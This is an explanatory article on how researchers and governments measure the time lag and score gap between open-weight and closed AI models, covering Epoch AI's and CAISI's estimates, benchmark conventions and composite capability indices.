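# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones: the measurements and their use in release and export policy

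## What the lag is and how it is defined

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. The strongest models have almost always been closed, and open-weight models have reached similar results some months later. Researchers and governments have tried to measure this delay, and their estimates since 2024 range from about three months to more than a year. The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests and partly because people have used the word "lag" for several different quantities.

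### Weights, and what changes when a developer publishes them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training sets their values using a very large number of examples, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed open-weight models in 2024 and described the effects of making weights public. Other people can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, with far less money and computing power than it takes to build one. They can use fine-tuning to add a language, but also to remove safeguards. They can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't need to send its records to the developer. The developer can then no longer see what users do with the model.

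The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take it back after release. A hosting site may delete the files, but people who already have them can keep sharing them. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The developer of a closed model who discovers a problem can ban users, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Open release permanently removes all of these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government.

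In measurements of the lag, a model counts as open-weight if the public can download its weights, regardless of its licence or whether its training data is disclosed. Open source is a stricter condition, and its standard definition requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included such an account. Some open releases also have licences that forbid commercial use.

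The choice of date matters much more, because companies now often announce a model, or offer it through their own service, before they publish the weights. NDTV reported that Alibaba showed its Qwen3.8 Max Preview while still only planning to release the weights, and Mozilla's ranking has a separate category for models whose weights have been promised but not yet released. Such a model is closed until its weights are out, so its release date as an open-weight model is the day they are published.

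### Measuring the distance

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test one skill, such as mathematics, while composite indices combine many tests into one score per model. On any benchmark or index, the closed frontier is the best score that any publicly known closed model has reached up to a given date. It stays level until a new model beats the record, so it rises in steps on a chart.

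The restriction to "publicly known" models matters because closed developers test models internally for months and sometimes never release them, so the best public models may be less capable than the best ones the companies have. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, adds this caution to his own figures, and the research institute Epoch AI gives it as one reason its May 2026 estimate may be too low.

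Governments want the gap measured in months because they can plan around a length of time. An official who knew only that the best closed model scored 159 on some index and the best open-weight model 152 would still know very little about what to do, or by when. According to AISI, the lag matters for preparation because network defenders can use the strongest closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights, so defenders and regulators have to finish any preparations before the lag runs out.

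The definition used from here on is as follows. Write C(s) for the closed frontier on date s, and O(t) for the best score of any open-weight model available on date t. The time lag on date t is

L(t) = t − (the latest date s, up to t, on which C(s) ≤ O(t)).

In words, take the best open-weight model of today, find the last day on which no closed model was better than it, and count the days since. If the open-weight model is level with today's closed frontier or above it, the lag is zero. The score gap is simpler:

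G(t) = C(t) − O(t),

the difference between the two best scores on the same day. On a chart with dates along the bottom, the time lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open staircases and the score gap is the vertical one.

The time lag measures how long ago closed models reached the capability that open-weight models have now matched. AISI is interested in the preparation window, which is the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its later appearance in an open-weight one. For a capability that is new today, nobody can measure that window yet. Using the lag to forecast it assumes that open developers will match the next capability at their past pace. AISI does not treat its own result as a prediction of whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

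### One invented series, several answers

Suppose that six models come out over thirteen months, all scored on one index.

| Date | Model | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | A | closed | 100 |
| 1 May, year 1 | B | closed | 110 |
| 1 July, year 1 | P | open-weight | 108 |
| 1 September, year 1 | C | closed | 120 |
| 1 January, year 2 | D | closed | 130 |
| 1 February, year 2 | Q | open-weight | 118 |

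On 1 July the best open-weight model is P, with a score of 108. Every closed model scored below that until B came out on 1 May, so the lag is two months (ignoring the odd day). No new open-weight model comes out until February, so the lag grows by a day every day, reaching four months on 1 September and nine months on 31 January. When Q comes out in February, the lag drops to five months, because C was the first closed model to score above 118.

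That autumn, the releases of C and D do not immediately change the time lag, but they widen the score gap from 2 points to 12 and then to 22. The release of Q narrows it back to 12.

Measuring the lag only on the days when open-weight models come out records it at its low points. In the series, the lag on those days is two months for P and five for Q, an average of three and a half. If the next open-weight model to beat Q appears on 1 June, the average over every day from 1 July to 31 May is about six months. Both averages are correct, but the first measures how far behind a new open-weight model is at launch, while the second measures how far behind the best available one is on an ordinary day. The second is closer to what a policymaker usually wants to know.

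By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the leading open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag only on release days, while Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate averages the daily lag since 1 January.

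There is also the choice of where to start counting. Take Q on its release day, 1 February, with its score of 118.

One convention counts from the release of the last closed model that the open-weight model has matched. Q beats B but not C, so the count starts with B's release on 1 May and the lag is nine months. Another convention counts from the release of the first closed model to pass the open-weight score, which is C on 1 September, so the lag is five months. This second convention fits the definition given above, because the closed frontier was last at or below 118 on the day before C came out. The two lags differ by the four months between the releases of B and C, even though the scores are not in doubt.

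A third convention counts a statistical tie as a match. Benchmark scores have a margin of error, so a model that scores 118 may be no worse than one that scores 120. If the margin is three points, Q matches C, and the first closed model clearly better than Q is D, which appeared on 1 January. The lag is then one month.

So the same six releases give a lag of nine months, five months or one month, depending on the convention. The invented example exaggerates these differences because its steps are large and far apart. In a year with many closed releases, the best closed score rises in smaller steps and the conventions give closer results. The choice still affects real estimates. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for early 2026 counts a statistical tie as catching up, and would be six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted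 DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model with a score of 125, as having caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 126.

AISI mixes conventions by looking for closed models that perform about as well as the open-weight one and counting from their release dates. A loose standard for "about as well" shortens the lag, while counting from the matched model's release lengthens it, so it is hard to predict whether a figure calculated this way will be higher or lower than the others. Definitions also differ in how they treat exact ties. Raschka and yaroslavvb both count from the first closed model to match or exceed the open-weight score. If Q had scored exactly 120, their rule would count from C's release and give five months. The formula above would give one month, because the closed frontier did not rise above 120 until D.

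### When progress speeds up

If the closed frontier rises at a steady rate, the score gap is roughly that rate multiplied by the time lag. A faster rate therefore widens the gap even if the lag stays the same. Suppose that from year 2 closed models in the invented series gain 20 points every four months instead of 10, and open-weight models still match each closed result five months later. Once open-weight models are also gaining 20 points at a time, the gap is about twice what it was, but the lag is still five months.

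Something like this acceleration has happened. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its composite Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without that ability was 6 points a year. A constant six-month lag would have meant a gap of about 3 points at the old rate and 7 at the new one. A growing gap in points is therefore weak evidence by itself that open-weight models are falling further behind in time. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving.

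### Open against closed, China against the United States

The lag between open-weight and closed models is different from the lag between Chinese and American models, though the first is often quoted as if it were the second. In the summer of 2024, the leading open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model until September, so by its count the open-weight lag briefly fell to zero. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months throughout the period from 2023, with a mean of seven, though it used a slightly different rule for ties in that comparison.

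The open–closed and Chinese–American comparisons began to overlap in 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, and since then most of the leading open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, while the leading American companies have kept their best models closed. Epoch AI says this is why its Chinese–American gap looks so much like its open–closed gap. Official assessments also combine the two distinctions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks at its release and still well short of the strongest closed US models. That assessment is accurate, but a reader could interpret it as a finding about either openness or China.

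Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, begins with Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. It later uses the same figure for the gap between "Eastern and Western frontier intelligence".

The open-weight lag and China's lag are equal only while the best open-weight model is Chinese, no closed Chinese model beats it, and the closed frontier is American. Either of the first two conditions can fail. Alibaba, for example, keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Qwen 3.6 Plus, released at the end of March, scores 149, and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January, scores 148. The best Chinese model in early April may therefore have been closed, although a one-point difference is well within the margin of error.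 When the best Chinese model is closed, China's lag is shorter than the open-weight lag.

Open-weight models from outside China have the opposite effect, if they are good enough to lead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American examples. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported further American releases in October 2026, after a year in which Chinese developers had mostly led. Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 the following month, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the strongest American open-weight model. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on the date when Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind.

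## Matching models one benchmark at a time: the one-year estimate of 2024

In November 2024, Epoch AI published *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, which estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about one year. For each benchmark, the researchers took a closed model's score, found the first open-weight model to reach it, and counted the months between the two releases. The estimate describes the models of 2023 and 2024, so it is no longer current, but people still pair models this way. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand, which makes it easy to see where the method is fragile.

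### How Epoch AI arrived at a year

TIME reported that the team, led by Ben Cottier, analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. The team counted Meta's Llama models as open because anyone could download the weights, although the models were not open source in the stricter sense and Meta made users accept a policy that ruled out military use.

If the 2024 study had admitted only models with unrestricted licences, it would have lost many of its strongest candidates and probably found a longer lag. In the data behind a February 2025 comparison, Epoch AI classified downloadable models as unrestricted, restricted in use, or non-commercial. It classified Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V2 and Google's Gemma 2 as restricted, and Mistral Large 2 as non-commercial.

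The benchmarks covered mathematics problems, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The most quoted pair was GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 16 months and nine days later, on 23 July 2024. Epoch AI judged that Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4. This count starts on the day the matched closed model came out, a convention that gave the longest of the three answers in the previous section's invented series.

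*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, reports that the lag between pairs of models ran from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The range is wide because one model seldom overtakes another at everything at once. An open-weight model that is good at mathematics but poor at general knowledge can pass a closed rival's mathematics score long before any open-weight model passes its knowledge score. Cottier told TIME that the best open model was on par with closed ones "but with a lag of about one year". A year is a reasonable round number, since the middle of the range is thirteen and a half months, but it doesn't show how much the lag varied by task.

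### The same models on a single test

The GPT-4 pairing can be reworked on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, using scores that Epoch AI published in February 2025. Epoch AI gave every model the same instructions, to think step by step and finish with the letter of an answer. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33% right.

Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on this test, far above GPT-4, but it was not the first open-weight model to match GPT-4. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had scored 33% in April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4's first release. On Epoch AI's later composite index, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, after fourteen months. Open-weight models therefore took thirteen, fourteen or sixteen months to match GPT-4, depending on the test.

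The choice of closed model for each pair also makes a large difference. The table applies the previous section's definition to four open-weight models and counts from the first closed model with a higher score.

| Open-weight model | Release | GPQA Diamond | First closed model to score higher | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 April 2024 | 33% | Claude 2, 11 July 2023 (35%) | 9 months |
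| Llama 3-70B | 18 April 2024 | 38% | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 (43%) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 42% | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 (43%) | 6 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 51% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 (56%) | 1 month |

Llama 3.1 405B was 16 months behind GPT-4 and one month behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 16 months is how long people waited for an open-weight model as good as GPT-4, and the one month is the gap between the best open-weight and best closed models of July 2024.

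The last column also shows how much a single release can change the lag. Within fourteen weeks the lag on this test fell from nine months to one, and most of the first drop happened overnight, because Mistral and Meta released models a day apart. Closed releases affect the lag just as much. Until 20 June the best closed score was 49%, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so if Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B five weeks earlier, it would have led on GPQA Diamond and the lag would have been zero. The July result does not depend on Meta alone, because Mistral Large 2 came out a day after Llama 3.1 405B and was about as close to the frontier, with a score of 49%.

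These scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives most of them an uncertainty of about three percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B differ by only five points, and the combined uncertainty on that difference is about four (the square root of 3.05² + 2.54²). If a statistical tie counts as a match, Llama 3.1 405B had caught up completely.

### Why the lag in computing power is a different quantity

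The 2024 study also measured the lag in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. That lag was about 15 months. Epoch AI referred back to the result in an August 2025 analysis, which the reference site Longterm Wiki has archived.

For an open-weight model the amount of compute is often easy to work out. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

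6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

OpenAI did not disclose the same information about GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated its compute from public sources. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. This uncertainty affects when open models caught up. By the central estimate, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 in July 2024. If the true figure is a little lower, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, at 1.8 × 10²⁵, had already passed it in June. If the true figure is near the top of the interval, even Llama 3.1 405B fell short.

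The lag in compute and the quoted lag in scores are both 16 months for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but this is a coincidence, since a model can score higher than another with less compute. DeepSeek-V2 used about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations in training, a twentieth of the central estimate for GPT-4, and beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond by nine points. DBRX, an open-weight model from the American company Databricks, used more than twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 and scored twelve points lower on the same benchmark.

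Because training methods improve, a developer who reaches a given score a year late can usually do so with less compute. The lag in scores can therefore shrink while the lag in compute stays the same. One advantage of measuring compute is that developers cannot raise it by training on the test questions. Compute is also the better guide to whether open developers have the resources for the next generation of models, but scores are needed to judge how capable the models are that an ordinary user can download today.

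### The forecast, and what happened

According to *Beyond the Binary*, Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly, an expectation that depended heavily on Meta. When the study came out, TIME noted that most observers thought Meta would release its next model, Llama 4, with open weights, which could shrink the gap further. That July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry. He also argued that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not depend on selling access to models. A month after the study, *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) still described Meta as committed to open weights for its frontier models "for the foreseeable future".

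At first the gap widened, as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 opened a large lead in late 2024. In its February 2025 comparison, Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model of the time, on GPQA Diamond and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition problems.

The comparison was also soon out of date. Epoch AI last updated it on 7 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its work on the subject, lists a newsletter from 31 January that already presented R1 as a rival to o1. Llama 4 followed that spring and did worse than expected. The forecast was roughly right that open models would catch up, but it had relied on Meta's plans, and Chinese developers did most of the catching up while Meta did little.

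Epoch AI's estimate of the lag fell from a year in 2024 to an average of about three months by October 2025, but part of that fall comes from a change in method, so it is hard to say how much the lag really shrank. The later estimate used a composite index and counted ties as matches. In the 2024 study, for example, Llama 3.1 405B arrived 16 months after GPT-4, but in the later index it is level with the best closed model of its day.

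An estimate by yaroslavvb is more useful here because it applies one rule throughout. It uses the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On that index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 drew level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and later fell to as little as 2.2 months, with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The narrowing was therefore real, at least on that index. Only 23 of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracks beat every open model before them, and only those 23 affect the lag.

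Not every test showed the gap narrowing. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. R1 was the first open reasoning model to perform really well on it, but it did not catch up with o1, and neither did an improved R1 released in May 2025. Eleven months after o1's release, the newer Chinese models Qwen3, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 had roughly matched DeepSeek but not surpassed it.

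Any average of matched pairs leaves out closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet, because their lag can't be measured until one catches up. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched o1 after eleven months, so an average of completed waits would exclude it. The longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished, so leaving them out makes the average too short.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

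These pairs include open-weight models of any size. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is too large to run on an ordinary home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models small enough to run at home trailed the best models of any kind.

The reference machine was a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500. A card's memory limits the size of the model it can run, so Epoch AI included only models with up to 40 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For the years of the earlier RTX 4090, the limit was 28 billion. The archived copy on Longterm Wiki gives lags of six months on the Artificial Analysis index and seven on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects. The lag was twelve months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

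Small models in 2025 were no further behind than open-weight models of every size had been in 2024, partly because of progress during the intervening nine months and partly because of Phi-4. Phi-4 was the best downloadable model on GPQA Diamond when o1 came out, and it also appears in Epoch AI's chart of models that run on a gaming card. Restricting the comparison to small models therefore made no difference to the lag on that test at that time. By the autumn of 2025 it probably did, since Epoch AI's figure for models of any size was down to three months. That figure came from a different index, however, so the two numbers should not be subtracted.

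The consumer result is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier range of 5 to 22 months, as Epoch noted, but almost any plausible result would be. More importantly, Epoch warned that developers are more likely to have optimised small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag measured on benchmarks. LMArena's twelve-month lag would fit that explanation, since its users ask their own questions, but a single figure is weak evidence.

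The size limit changes who has the capability. Epoch AI pointed out in a summary of its work from 2025 that billions of people have access to models that run on a personal computer. A lag measured for the largest open-weight models applies mostly to the companies, universities and governments that can run them.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A benchmark can help estimate how far a model lags only if the model's score is neither near the bottom nor near the top. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so guessing gets about 25% right. Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, scored the same as guessing in Epoch AI's tests, so its result can't show whether it was one year behind closed models or three. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* calls Llama 2-70B the first open model to approach the frontier, based on four benchmarks that mattered at the time.

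The distortion is more misleading at the top of the scale, because it makes open models appear to have caught up. Once closed models answer nearly every question correctly, their best score has almost no room to rise. Open-weight models reach the same score some months later, and the measured lag falls to zero even if closed models have kept improving. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence of equal ability on a test where most good models score near the maximum.

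Benchmarks also test models more or less as their developers released them. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, told TIME that open models may outperform closed ones after being trained for a specific task. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records may have no lag on the task it needs, but a general benchmark would not show this.

Researchers can avoid the floor and the ceiling by moving to harder tests as models improve, as SemiAnalysis does by dividing the period since 2022 into eras. But the lags of 2023 and 2026 are then measured on different tests. A change in the lag may reflect the models or the new questions, and the pairs alone are not enough to tell which.

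## Combining many benchmarks into one score: why Epoch finds four months and CAISI eight

A single benchmark can measure the lag only while its questions are neither too hard nor too easy for the models being compared. A composite index places many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI and CAISI (2026) both build such an index using statistical methods from educational testing, but in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months and CAISI at about eight.

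Epoch and CAISI disagreed much less about how good the models were than about how many months they trailed. Each placed a leading open-weight model from April 2026 close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from how they converted that result into a lag in months.

### Item response theory

If two students sit different exams and both get 70%, nobody can say who did better without knowing which exam was harder. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which a model's chance of solving a task is

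p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The model's chance of success is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

The formula is easier to interpret in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. A model with three times another's odds on an easy task therefore has three times its odds on a hard one, so one number can describe the difference between them. This is a strong assumption, because a real model may be far ahead of another in mathematics and behind it in programming.

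The researchers estimate the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) together from a grid of results, with a row for each model and a column for each task. They look for the values that best fit the whole grid. A task gets a high difficulty if even strong models fail it, and a model gets a high ability if it solves such tasks. Some results can be missing. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B's results connect the two tests, so the method can compare A with C.

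### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the Epoch AI paper that introduced the method, uses the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark as a whole, and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Take a model whose capability is 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 0.2 it would score 88%, and with a slope of 0.1 it would score 73%. CAISI can do without a slope because it gives every task its own difficulty. A whole benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and the mixture affects how fast the total score goes up.

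Epoch AI needs only one score per model and benchmark, so it can use other people's published results. Epoch AI says the index draws on 41 benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of which models academic papers evaluate, took its capability data from an April 2026 copy of the index with about 165 models and 1,470 scores. Testing every model on all 41 benchmarks would have produced almost 6,800 scores, so nearly four-fifths of the possible scores are missing. The index therefore depends heavily on models that connect one benchmark to another by having scores on both.

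Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. Good results on hard benchmarks raise a model's score most. A highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its field.

The meaning of an 8-point difference is less clear. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The statistical model determines the size of the steps on the ECI scale. This objection applies to the score gap but hardly to the time lag, because stretching or squeezing the scale without reordering the models would not change the date on which a closed model first beat a given open-weight model's score.

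Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when it adds results, so old scores can change. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, scored 134.8 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 140.6 in its May 2026 table. GPT-5 scored 150 in both. Comparing an open-weight score from one table with a closed score from the other could give a lag that is wrong by months.

### From three months to four

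In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, with an average score gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

The May calculation averages the daily time lag over the period. It uses the definition given at the start, except that a record-holder counts as better only if it is significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

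Epoch AI uses a method called the bootstrap to decide what counts as "significantly better". It draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then estimates the whole index again. It repeats this many times, and each model's score varies slightly between repetitions. If the open-weight model beats the older record-holder in at least 5% of the repetitions, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

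Epoch AI compares the two models within each repetition because many errors affect both of them. For example, a draw that makes one benchmark look harder raises the score of every model that did well on it. The 90% interval is 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6, the leading open-weight model of April 2026, and 155.4 to 165.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These intervals overlap, but if the two scores rise and fall together, GPT-5.5 may still score higher in almost every repetition.

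The 5% rule is lenient toward open-weight models, especially those with few test results. Their scores are very uncertain, which makes them more likely to win 5% of the repetitions. The score of the open-weight GLM-4.6, for example, has an interval 14 points wide. Having less data on open-weight models therefore tends to shorten the measured lag.

Epoch AI's headline figure is four months, but it gets six when it requires a strictly higher score. Both figures use the same models, benchmarks and days, so the difference comes entirely from the headline figure's more lenient rule.

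One argument for some leniency is that a record-holder has the highest of many uncertain scores, and the highest is more likely than most to have benefited from luck. *How far behind are open models?*, a later analysis with the same title as Epoch AI's 2024 study, calls this a winner's-curse bias. It can favour closed models because benchmark organisations usually test more of them, and a strict rule would then make the lag look too long. But the 5% threshold is a statistical convention, and nothing suggests that it corrects for this bias by the right amount.

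The score gap can be measured without a rule about ties. The May average was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI describes this as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At Epoch AI's own trend of 14 points a year, the closed frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points, and between six and nine and a half months to cover the range from 7 to 11. Epoch AI did not publish this conversion, which assumes that progress follows a straight line. Even so, a score gap equal to about seven months does not fit well with Epoch AI's headline estimate of four.

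Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too low. Companies never release some of their closed models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were losing ground. The October average covers almost three years, including the summer of 2024, when the lag briefly fell to zero. The May average covers only five months, in which few models held the lead among open-weight models, and Epoch AI re-estimated the scores between the two averages. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its research on open-weight models had no newer estimate of the general lag, but it had a newer estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills.

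### One model and four possible lags

Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends heavily on how it is counted. Moonshot published the model's weights on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's May table. The first closed model with a higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Counting between those two release dates puts Kimi K2.6 153 days behind, or about five months.

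Someone else might count from GPT-5 Pro, the last record-holder that Kimi K2.6 had beaten. OpenAI released it on 7 October 2025, which makes the lag 195 days. A third person might choose a well-known model of about the same ability, such as GPT-5, which scored only 1.6 points lower. Counting from its release on 7 August gives 256 days, or nearly eight and a half months.

Treating small leads as ties has the opposite effect and shortens the lag. GPT-5.2 Pro, from 11 December, scored 2.6 points higher than Kimi K2.6. If the bootstrap counted that as a tie, the lag would be measured from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models, and would be 74 days.

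All four answers come from the same table of scores. They run from two and a half months to more than eight, a range that includes both headline figures from May.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation a week later. CAISI ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its set-up for mistakes by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond. It also controlled how much text each model could process and which software tools it could use. Epoch AI has less control over these conditions because it gathers many results from elsewhere.

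The evaluation compares four models on nine benchmarks. A separate chart of progress over time covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks fall into five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gave each domain the same weight and divided it equally among its benchmarks.

On the chart, CAISI drew one straight line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones. It concluded that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. It also found that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out. CAISI explains in the appendix how it estimated the scores, but not exactly how it converted them into a lag. Comparing the lines and matching V4 Pro to GPT-5 give similar lags here, but the two methods could easily differ for a model above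 or below its country's line.

CAISI converts the IRT abilities into a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has 999, V4 Pro has 800 and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, has 749. Every 200 points mean a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are higher by a factor of

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

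GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time, and 58% of the time if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time.

The scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro each have a margin of error of 28 points, which is small compared with the 460-point gap between them. This margin does not account for how the result would change with a different choice of benchmarks. The margin matters more when scores are closer. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, but their combined margin of error is about 54, so the two are roughly tied.

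GPT-5.4 mini is also the only American model in CAISI's cost comparison, which excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A customer who could afford only models at this price would therefore have seen no clear lag.

### The benchmarks behind the gap

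The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is very uneven. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, according to CAISI, and the difference in percentage points.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
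| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 3 |

Three benchmarks account for most of the difference between the two estimates. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, models must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a set that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private.

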